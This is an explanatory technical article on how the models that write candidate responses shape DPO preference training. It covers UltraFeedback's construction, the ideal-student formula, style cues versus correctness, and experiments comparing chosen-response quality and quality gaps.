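# The Strength and Diversity of the Models That Write Candidate Responses for Preference Training

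## What is a model pool, and how does it become preference pairs?

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chat model. A developer takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The developer then adjusts the model, called the student, to make it more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one.

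Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many open projects sample candidate responses from existing language models and let another language model, the judge, decide which is better. The models that write the candidates make up the model pool. A pool can hold one model or thirty, strong or weak. The models can come from a single family (one developer's series, such as Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters) or from a dozen, and the pool may include the student itself.

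### From pretrained model to preference training

Pretraining on raw text produces a model that continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually follow it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses without showing it rejected ones. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) followed this order in *Zephyr*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference pairs. When they skipped SFT, the model learned nothing useful from the pairs and did very badly on chat benchmarks.

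For the preference stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had introduced as a simpler route to an older goal. The older method first trains a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the student's scores while penalizing drift from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues worked out what the ideal student under that objective looks like. For such a student, the reward of a response equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio (the student's probability for the response over the starting model's), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. When two responses answer the same prompt, the prompt term cancels. The student can then stand in for the reward model, and training comes down to minimizing the average of this loss over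 all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $s(y)$ is the student's shift on a response: the logarithm of the ratio just described, written as a difference. It is positive if the student gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less.
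- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before DPO began, normally the SFT model.
- $\beta$ sets how tightly the reference model holds the student. Tunstall and colleagues used 0.1.
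- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

At the first training step, the student and the reference model are identical, so both shifts equal 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training, the student's probability for the chosen response is $e^5$ (about 148) times the reference model's, and its probability for the rejected response is the reference model's divided by $e^5$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the input to $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$, and the loss falls to about 0.31. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a total shift of 2 instead of 10 would lower the loss by the same amount, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference model.

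Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down, with a weight that depends on how the student orders the two. The weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.27 after the shift just described. It approaches 0 for pairs the student orders correctly by a wide margin and 1 for pairs it gets badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

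### On-policy and off-policy responses

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues first described, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. They added that practitioners would rather reuse a public dataset. If the model that wrote the dataset's responses was not available, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, so that its output would be closer to the dataset's text before preference training began.

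Responses are on-policy if the student writes them and off-policy if another model does ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model under training). *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict sense of on-policy, in which the student's current parameters generate the responses during training. One way to get such data is iterative DPO, where the developer trains for a round, samples responses from the updated student, labels them and trains again. In a looser sense, responses sampled once from the student before training starts also count as on-policy, although they become a little less representative of the student as it changes. The paper's off-policy data are the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset used in much of the work on model pools.

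### UltraFeedback, step by step

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) began with 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. They include questions that invite false answers, prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and conventional language-processing tasks.

They then assembled 17 models. The table lists them by group, with the mean score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4 gave each model's responses. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated these means afterwards in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

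| Group | Models and mean GPT-4 score |
|---|---|
| Commercial | GPT-4 (4.50), GPT-3.5-turbo (4.48), Bard (4.12) |
| LLaMA series | WizardLM 70B (4.14), 13B (3.91) and 7B (3.44); LLaMA2-Chat 70B (3.91), 13B (3.78) and 7B (3.39); UltraLM 65B (3.69) and 13B (3.63); Vicuna 33B (3.95); Alpaca 7B (2.97) |
| Other | MPT-30B-Chat (3.92), StarChat (3.13), Pythia-12B (2.60), Falcon-40B-Instruct (2.57) |

For each instruction, Cui and colleagues drew four different models at random from a pool of 17. If every model was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 wrote a candidate for only about 24% of the instructions, and about 57% had no candidate from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The best response to many instructions therefore came from a middling open model.

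Each of the four models also received a guiding principle in its system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede the user's message). The principles concerned helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or the expression of confidence. Under one of them, the model had to end its response with a percentage for how sure it was. The principle was drawn separately for each response, so two responses to the same instruction can differ in the principle used as well as in the model that wrote them.

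GPT-4 then scored about 256,000 responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5. It received all four responses to an instruction together, with a description of what each score means, and had to give a reason for every score.

At this point, UltraFeedback has four scored responses per instruction, but DPO requires pairs. The usual conversion comes from Tunstall and colleagues, who averaged each response's four scores, took the response with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected.

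An invented prompt shows the whole path. Suppose the instruction is "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" and the draw gives GPT-4, WizardLM 13B, LLaMA2-Chat 7B and Falcon-40B-Instruct. LLaMA2-Chat, under an honesty principle, hedges everything. Falcon recommends boiling water, which would shrink the wool. GPT-4, as judge, returns these scores:

| Model | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
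|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| WizardLM 13B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

GPT-4's response, with an absolute quality of 4.75, becomes the chosen one. The rejected response is equally likely to be WizardLM's, LLaMA2-Chat's or Falcon's, which makes the quality gap (chosen minus rejected) 0.75, 1.00 or 2.25 respectively. Always rejecting the lowest scorer would make the gap 2.25 every time. Tunstall and colleagues preferred to pick at random because it adds variety and makes the two responses in a pair harder to tell apart.

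The strongest model drawn does not always get the highest score. In a real example from Cui and colleagues, about when to take vitamin D, GPT-4 rated its own response 4 for instruction-following and UltraLM 13B's response 5.

The preference pairs depend on how reliable these scores are. On 400 comparisons from UltraFeedback and three test sets, GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%, because ties counted as a third outcome. The annotators agreed with one another about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them, so GPT-4 is roughly as good as one more annotator. A given reader would still dispute the order of many pairs.

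### Why the pool holds several sizes of one family

Cui and colleagues worried that a student might learn writing style rather than quality. If every good response in the dataset came from a model that writes in numbered lists, and every bad one from a model that does not, numbered lists would be a style cue, a surface feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses without bearing on their quality. The student could then learn the lists and little else. To prevent this, they included models of different sizes from the same series, so that one writing style appears at several levels of quality and does not predict which response is better.

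The mean scores suggest that this worked in part. The three WizardLM models range from 3.44 to 4.14 and the three LLaMA2-Chat models from 3.39 to 3.91, so either family can win or lose against the other depending on the sizes drawn. The two OpenAI models, however, have the highest mean scores, and the pool has no weak model that writes like them, so whatever is distinctive in their style predicts a high score. GPT-4 is also the judge, and Cui and colleagues concede that such judges can favor certain styles and lengths.

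### Four designs for making pairs

UltraFeedback's method is one of several. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides preference datasets into single-model data, where both responses in a pair come from one model, and multi-model data, where they come from different models. Four designs recur across these two categories.

The simplest model pool is a single model sampled repeatedly. Generation involves chance, so the model can give five different responses to the same prompt, and a judge or reward model can pick the best and worst as a preference pair. BeaverTails, a safety dataset, used this method to get its responses from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. If the sampled model is also the one being trained, the pairs are on-policy. Because both responses come from the same model, they share a style and can differ only as much as its responses vary between attempts.

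UltraFeedback uses a mixed pool of models and a judge that scores their responses. Later pools are larger, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 open-weight models from 12 families. Judging is the expensive part. UltraFeedback's procedure needs four scored responses per prompt, while finding the true best and worst responses from a 30-model pool requires scoring all 30.

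Pairing a fixed strong model with a fixed weak one avoids that expense, because the label depends only on which model wrote the response. In Intel's dataset orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4's response is always chosen and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's is always rejected. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) pairs responses from a larger and a smaller model in the same family, and always labels the larger model's as chosen. Some labels will be wrong, since the weak model sometimes writes the better response.

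The Olmo 3 team used this design to train a version of its openly documented models that reasons at length before answering. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a judged pool needs many varied models to produce useful contrasts, and too few open models published their reasoning to fill one. The team therefore built every pair from a Qwen3 32B response and a Qwen3 0.6B response. For the version that answers directly, it combined such pairs with pairs from a judged pool.

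The fourth design pairs a strong model's response with the student's own. Wang and colleagues built one dataset with GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the student's as rejected, and a variant in which a reward model ranked the two responses. Each pair contains one off-policy response and one on-policy response.

Moving from one design to another changes several things at once. A developer who switches from sampling the student twice to pairing its response with one from GPT-4o will usually raise the absolute quality of the chosen response and widen the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The switch also puts a different writing style on each side of every pair. A developer who compares only those two datasets cannot tell which of these changes caused any difference in results.

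### What counts as a stronger model

Researchers measure the strength of a model in a pool in three main ways, and Geng and colleagues used all three. The first is the model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Their main experiments used eleven, which covered knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. The second is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote. The rating is calculated from these votes and works like a chess rating. Geng and colleagues used it to remove responses from UltraFeedback that came from models rated near or above a small Llama 3 model. The third is the mean score from a judge, in their case GPT-4o, which graded 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

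These measures often agree about large differences in strength but can disagree about small ones. An average can also hide large differences between subjects. Qwen 2.5 3B and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, have nearly the same average on the eleven benchmarks, 57.5 and 57.2. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scores 63.1 and the student 31.2, while on DROP, a reading comprehension test, Qwen scores 31.5 and the student 61.2. So whether Qwen is a stronger or weaker teacher for that student depends on the subject.

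Two tests can even rank the same two models in opposite orders when both use the same judge. In results that Tunstall and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5-turbo beats LLaMA2-Chat 70B by 7.94 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares single responses with those of a fixed baseline model, LLaMA2-Chat 70B is ahead, beating the baseline in 92.7% of comparisons, while GPT-3.5-turbo beats it in 89.4%.

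Parameter count is an even rougher guide when comparing models from different families. In UltraFeedback, Falcon with 40 billion parameters scored below Alpaca with 7 billion. Length also distorts judge-based measures, because judges tend to prefer longer responses. Many experiments on model pools grade the trained student with AlpacaEval 2, which therefore reports a length-controlled win rate. This is how often the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, after a correction for length.

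## How does the choice of models enter the training objective?

The DPO loss contains the student, the reference model, $\beta$ and the text of two responses. It has no term for which models wrote the responses, how strong those models are, or how good the responses are. The models in the pool can therefore affect training only by changing which responses are chosen, which are rejected, and how often.

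Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put this dependence into a formula. For a given prompt $x$, let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen response is $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. A student that minimized the DPO loss perfectly would then be

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

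The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the probabilities are the values of the right-hand side for every possible response, rescaled to add up to 1. Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that is large when the response is much more common on the chosen side than on the rejected side.

The pool of models and the labelling rule together determine that ratio. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) separates the two explicitly, treating preference data as the product of a distribution of prompts, a distribution of responses and a rule for preferring one response to another. If a judge labelled pairs by coin flip, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ would be identical for any pool, so the ratio would be 1 everywhere and the ideal student would equal the reference model. The same would happen with a careful judge if every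 model in the pool wrote the same response to each prompt.

### Where the formula comes from

Pan and colleagues prove the result by differentiating the loss with respect to each response's probability and checking that this solution makes every derivative zero. A shorter derivation considers two possible responses to one prompt, $a$ and $b$. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, as they assume, then pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$.

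On these pairs, the loss is that of a forecaster who predicts that $a$ will win with probability $\sigma(\beta[s(a) - s(b)])$, where $s$ is the student's shift from the reference model. Such a loss is lowest when the forecast equals the actual rate of wins, which requires

$$\beta\,[s(a) - s(b)] = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

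The right-hand side splits into a term for $a$ and a term for $b$, so the student can satisfy the condition for all pairs of responses at once by making $\beta\,s(y)$ equal to $\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant. Exponentiating then gives the formula.

Independence is a strong assumption that most judged datasets violate. In UltraFeedback pairs, the rejected response never scores higher than the chosen one, so if the chosen response scores 3, the rejected one must score 3 or less. The assumption does hold when a developer always pairs a fixed strong model with a fixed weak one and labels the responses by model size, because neither model sees the other's answer and nobody compares the two. Then $\pi_w$ is the strong model's distribution and $\pi_l$ is the weak model's.

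Without independence, the log-odds need not split into one term per response. They still do under the Bradley–Terry model, which the original derivation of DPO assumes. In that model every response has a fixed score, and $a$ beats $b$ with probability $\sigma(\text{score of } a - \text{score of } b)$. Given unlimited data in which every response could appear, the ideal student then depends only on the scores and the reference model, not on who wrote the responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the pool has no effect only when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. If preferences deviate from it at all, as they almost always do in practice, no student can match the preferences for every pair. DPO then produces a compromise that depends on how often the pool produces each response, and more data from the same pool does not remove this dependence.

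A student with limited flexibility also has to fit some comparisons at the expense of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy case in which responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the student has a single adjustable number. Raising the probability of response 1 always lowers that of response 2, the best one. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward. With fifty comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and only five of each other pair, DPO ranked the best response last, and the average reward fell below its starting value.

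### Style against correctness

The formula shows how a style cue can far outweigh quality. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that responses differ only in whether they are correct and whether they use a certain style, such as numbered lists. The two features are independent. Chosen responses are correct 80% of the time and use the style 90% of the time, compared with 60% and 10% for rejected responses.

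| Response | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the style | 72% | 6% | 12 |
| Correct, without it | 8% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Wrong, with the style | 18% | 4% | 4.5 |
| Wrong, without it | 2% | 36% | 0.06 |

The odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 among chosen responses and 1.5 to 1 among rejected ones, so the ideal student's odds of being correct rise by a factor of $4/1.5$, or about 2.7. The odds of the style are 9 to 1 among chosen responses and 1 to 9 among rejected ones, so the student's odds of using it rise by a factor of 81. A student that starts at 50% on both features ends up correct 73% of the time and using the style 99% of the time. A wrong answer with the style also becomes about 30 times more likely relative to a correct answer without it.

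Suppose that a mixed pool brings the style rates to 55% among chosen responses and 45% among rejected ones, with correctness unchanged. The style factor drops to about 1.5. The student still reaches 73% correct, but its use of the style rises only from 50% to 60%, and training now makes a correct answer without the style more likely relative to a wrong one with it. Cui and colleagues included several sizes of one model family in UltraFeedback to get this effect. Adding models helps only if it brings the style rates of chosen and rejected responses closer together. A mixed pool in which the stronger models all share a style could leave the factor at 81 or raise it.

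### Do the chosen responses set a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues read the formula as a reason to focus on the quality of the chosen responses. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the ideal student is exactly $\pi_w$, a copy of whatever wrote the chosen responses. They add that one should not expect a student to do much better than its chosen responses. In their experiments, the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the quality of the rejected ones.

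The formula has no such ceiling. If a student that is already correct 90% of the time trains on the pairs from the example, where only 80% of the chosen responses are correct, its odds of being correct rise from 9-to-1 to 24-to-1, which is 96% accuracy. Imitating the chosen responses would have lowered its accuracy to 80%.

Rejected responses also affect the ratio as much as chosen ones do. If they were correct 40% of the time instead of 60%, the factor for correctness would be 6 instead of 2.7. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) considers the case where the reference model writes the chosen responses, and derives the rejected distribution that would lead DPO to any given target. In principle, then, a developer could steer the student entirely by choosing what to reject. Pan and colleagues argue that two rejected distributions often give similar ratios if they differ only on responses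 that are rare among the chosen ones. That is plausible but depends on the distributions, so the claim that chosen responses matter more than rejected ones is empirical and does not follow from the formula.

### Why real training stops far short

Most developers set $\beta$ well below 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10, and the factors in the first example become about 18,000 for correctness and $10^{19}$ for style, far larger than any real student reaches.

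Part of the reason is that training is short and each update is small. Pan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and two passes over the data in batches of 32. With one pair for each of their 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, that is about 2,600 updates. The weight on each pair also shrinks as the student separates the two responses, so progress slows well before the end of training.

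The data could not determine the ideal solution anyway. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, so a given chosen response appears once as chosen and never as rejected, which makes the ratio of the two counts infinite. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, similarly show that when preferences always go one way, the best possible ratio between the probabilities of the two responses is infinite. The student can still learn what chosen responses have in common across thousands of prompts, such as being correct or using numbered lists. The formula is a better guide to which of these features the data favor, and how strongly, than to the final result of training.

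Chen, Malladi and colleagues also compared real models with perfectly optimized ones by how often each gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Zephyr-7B-DPO, from Tunstall and colleagues, did so for 42% of the pairs in the AlpacaFarm validation set. A perfectly optimized model would have done so for 99%, the median over a range of $\beta$ values. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability, but correcting for length only changed the figures to 54% and 98%. Zephyr had not trained on AlpacaFarm pairs, so some of the gap may come from the change of data.

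The loss explains much of the rest, because it falls when the model raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model, even if the rejected response remains more likely. If the reference model gives the rejected response $e^{20}$ times the probability of the chosen one, shifting the log of that ratio by 10 in favor of the chosen response more than halves the loss at $\beta = 0.1$, yet the rejected response is still $e^{10}$ times as likely.

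### A response that no model wrote

The ratio is undefined for a response that never appears on either side. Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem shows that if a good response is absent from the data, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged. When no model in the pool can solve a problem, no pair contains the solution, so the loss does not train the student to produce it.

In a companion result, a response that appears in the data gains probability only if it beats the alternatives there more often than the current student predicts. If the student already overestimates how often a good response wins, the update lowers that response's probability.

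The proof treats the student as a table with a separate entry for every response, so training can change one entry without changing the rest. Even in a real table, raising one probability would lower others, because they must add up to 1. A neural network fits the assumption much less well because it uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response. Training on one worked algebra solution therefore changes the probabilities of many others that no model in the pool wrote. Without shared parameters, preference training could not improve answers to new prompts.

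DPO controls only the margin between the two responses, so it can have the unwanted side effect of lowering the probability of both. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this happening while the margin grows, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data too. The probability a pair loses must go to other responses, many of which are not in the data.

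*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that lowering the probability of rejected responses also lowers that of most other responses and concentrates probability on those the student already favored. This "squeezing effect" is strongest when the rejected response was already improbable under the student, which is likely if a model very unlike the student wrote it. The coverage theorem is therefore best taken to mean that training doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a response absent from the data, though that probability may still change a great deal.

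### When DPO turns into imitation

The choice of rejected responses has almost no effect in one common design, where a stronger model writes the chosen responses in advance and the student writes a fresh rejected response at every step. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses.

If $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair's update stays near its starting value of 0.5. The push against the rejected responses then averages out to nearly nothing. The student produces its likely responses often and its unlikely ones rarely, and in exactly those proportions the pushes on its probabilities cancel, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. What remains is approximately

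$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{SFT loss}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student has moved from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05 relative to the SFT loss. When Pan and colleagues ran both methods on the same UltraFeedback-based responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6% with DPO and to 35.8% with continued SFT.

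The cancellation depends on sampling from the current student. Many developers instead sample the student once, before training, and use those responses throughout. The first update still points in the SFT direction on average, but as the student changes, the old responses no longer match its output and the push against them stops cancelling. Suppose that the chosen responses are correct 80% of the time and the student's original ones 60%. SFT would train the student toward 80% accuracy. With frozen rejected responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal DPO solution has odds of about 27,000 to 1 in favor of a correct answer, so DPO keeps pushing the student's accuracy above that of the chosen responses. DPO also amplifies any style that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

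## Do responses from stronger models make better preference data?

The evidence is mixed on whether responses from a stronger model, such as GPT-4, train a better student than responses from a weaker one, such as Alpaca 7B. Students trained on responses from UltraFeedback's strongest and weakest models performed almost equally well. But when researchers sorted individual responses by quality, higher-quality chosen responses produced a clearly better student, at least on AlpacaEval 2.

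### Sorting by model

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback's 17 models into three groups by the mean score GPT-4 had given their responses:

- **Strong (4.12 to 4.50):** GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, WizardLM 70B and Bard.
- **Middle (3.63 to 3.95):** Vicuna 33B, MPT-30B-Chat, LLaMA2-Chat 70B and 13B, WizardLM 13B, and UltraLM 65B and 13B.
- **Weak (2.57 to 3.44):** WizardLM 7B, LLaMA2-Chat 7B, StarChat, Alpaca 7B, Pythia-12B and Falcon-40B-Instruct.

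By 2026 standards, even the models in the strong group are weak. For each group, they kept only its models' responses and paired the best response to each prompt with a random lower-scoring one. This produced three sets of 10,000 prompts. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, on each set and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks in six categories.

| Training data | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction-following | Average |
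|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Strong group | 55.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 58.9 | 90.1 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle group | 55.2 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 60.6 | 91.5 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak group | 55.2 | 47.3 | 45.4 | 60.5 | 90.4 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| All 60,908 pairs | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The strong group came last, though only 0.8 points behind the middle group. Ivison and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's decisions about which response is better matter more than the strength of the models that write the responses.

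That conclusion is slightly stronger than the results support. None of the small sets improved the student by more than 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the full dataset, so no group could stand out by much. The small sets probably fell short mostly because they had fewer pairs. In the same study, about 10,000 pairs with responses from all 17 models gave averages of 58.6 on prompts from UltraChat and 58.1 on prompts from Evol-Instruct, two of UltraFeedback's sources. The middle group did about as well with seven models.

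UltraFeedback's design also put the strong group at a disadvantage. Each prompt got responses from only four models, drawn with equal chances, so about 22% of prompts would have responses from two or more of the four strong models, and nine in ten of those would have exactly two. The pair therefore usually consisted of the only two strong responses to the prompt, with the better one as the chosen response.

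### Sorting by response

Pan and colleagues sorted individual responses by quality. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is based on Llama 3.1. For each of their UltraFeedback prompts, they gathered the four original responses, two more from a later version of the dataset, and others from Mistral models. They scored the responses with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, and kept five per prompt, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. The mean scores of these tiers were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. Only the differences between scores matter, since the scale has no natural zero.

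They then trained the student on different combinations of tiers, averaging the results of three runs for each. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the length-controlled win rate. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

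| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before DPO | | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
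| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the chosen response from the low tier to the best increased the win rate by 10.7 points. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the tier of the rejected response changed the win rate by only 2.9 points, even though the rejected tiers are further apart in score than the chosen ones.

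Pan and colleagues saw no consistent trend in how the quality of rejected responses affected results. But on UltraFeedback, the win rate, MMLU and IFEval all fall at every step as the rejected response improves, so bad rejected responses seem to have helped a little. On their second dataset, Open Assistant 2, which has 4,603 prompts, raising the chosen tier lifted the win rate from 15.2 to 20.9. When the rejected tier changed, the win rate stayed between 19.2 and 20.9. The worst rejected tier again did best, but the others followed no particular order.

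### Chosen quality or a wider gap?

Raising the chosen tier while always rejecting the worst response also widens the quality gap, in this case from 3.6 to 7.6 points on the reward model's scale. Either change could have produced the improvement. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, with different combinations of chosen quality and gap. Here they are in order of chosen quality:

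| Mean score of chosen responses | Mean quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate rises consistently with the quality of the chosen responses, but not with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. When the gap was about 3.5, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points (from 24.3 to 33.0), and when it was about 1.4, they raised it by 7.1 points (from 21.3 to 28.4). Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

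The paper also attributes gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points to a wider gap "when chosen quality is held constant". But in those comparisons the chosen responses in the wide-gap dataset score 0.6 and 1.4 points higher, so their higher quality accounts for some of the gain. The comparisons with identical chosen responses better isolate the effect of the gap.

If chosen quality rises while the gap stays constant, the rejected responses must improve by the same amount, so the 8.7 points measure the benefit of improving both. But better rejected responses did not help the student elsewhere in these experiments, so the better chosen responses probably account for the gain.

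Pan and colleagues also tested whether the student's own responses could make up for low-quality chosen responses. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the student wrote eight responses, and the one with the highest reward score replaced a response in the pair. The paper describes the student's responses as rejected responses, although its printed procedure makes the student's response the chosen one whenever it outscores the original.

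With chosen responses from the best tier, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with 10% on-policy data and to 39.2 with 20%. With poorer chosen responses, it rose from 25.8 to 27.7 with 10% and to 27.4 with 20%. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but does not make up for bad ones.

The baseline for the poorer data looks wrong. The paper gives those chosen responses a mean score of −4.18, which is the medium tier's score, but uses the low tier's results as the baseline. Using the medium tier's result of 26.7 would cut the gains to 1.0 and 0.7 points, which would strengthen the conclusion. The benefit also varies by benchmark. With the better data, GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2 at 10%, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

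### The same result with a different judge

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in the same student without using a reward model to sort the data. The study collected responses from a pool of 17 open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each one from 0 to 9. It then compared three sets of pairs, in which the chosen response scored 8 or more, exactly 7, or 6 or less, with the same distribution of quality gaps in each set.

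Training on the high-scoring pairs beat training on the low-scoring ones by an average of 9.35 points across the benchmarks. The difference was 9.22 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 on ArenaHard, where a language model also judges the answers. Four of the eight candidates for each prompt came from the student itself, so a high-scoring chosen response did not have to come from a stronger model.

### Which benchmarks move

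AlpacaEval 2 is far more sensitive to preference data than most other benchmarks. When Pan and colleagues raised the quality of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback from the low tier to the best, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 10.7 points, nearly half of the total gain across five benchmarks. The other gains were 6.1 points on TruthfulQA, 3.4 on MMLU, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.9 on IFEval.

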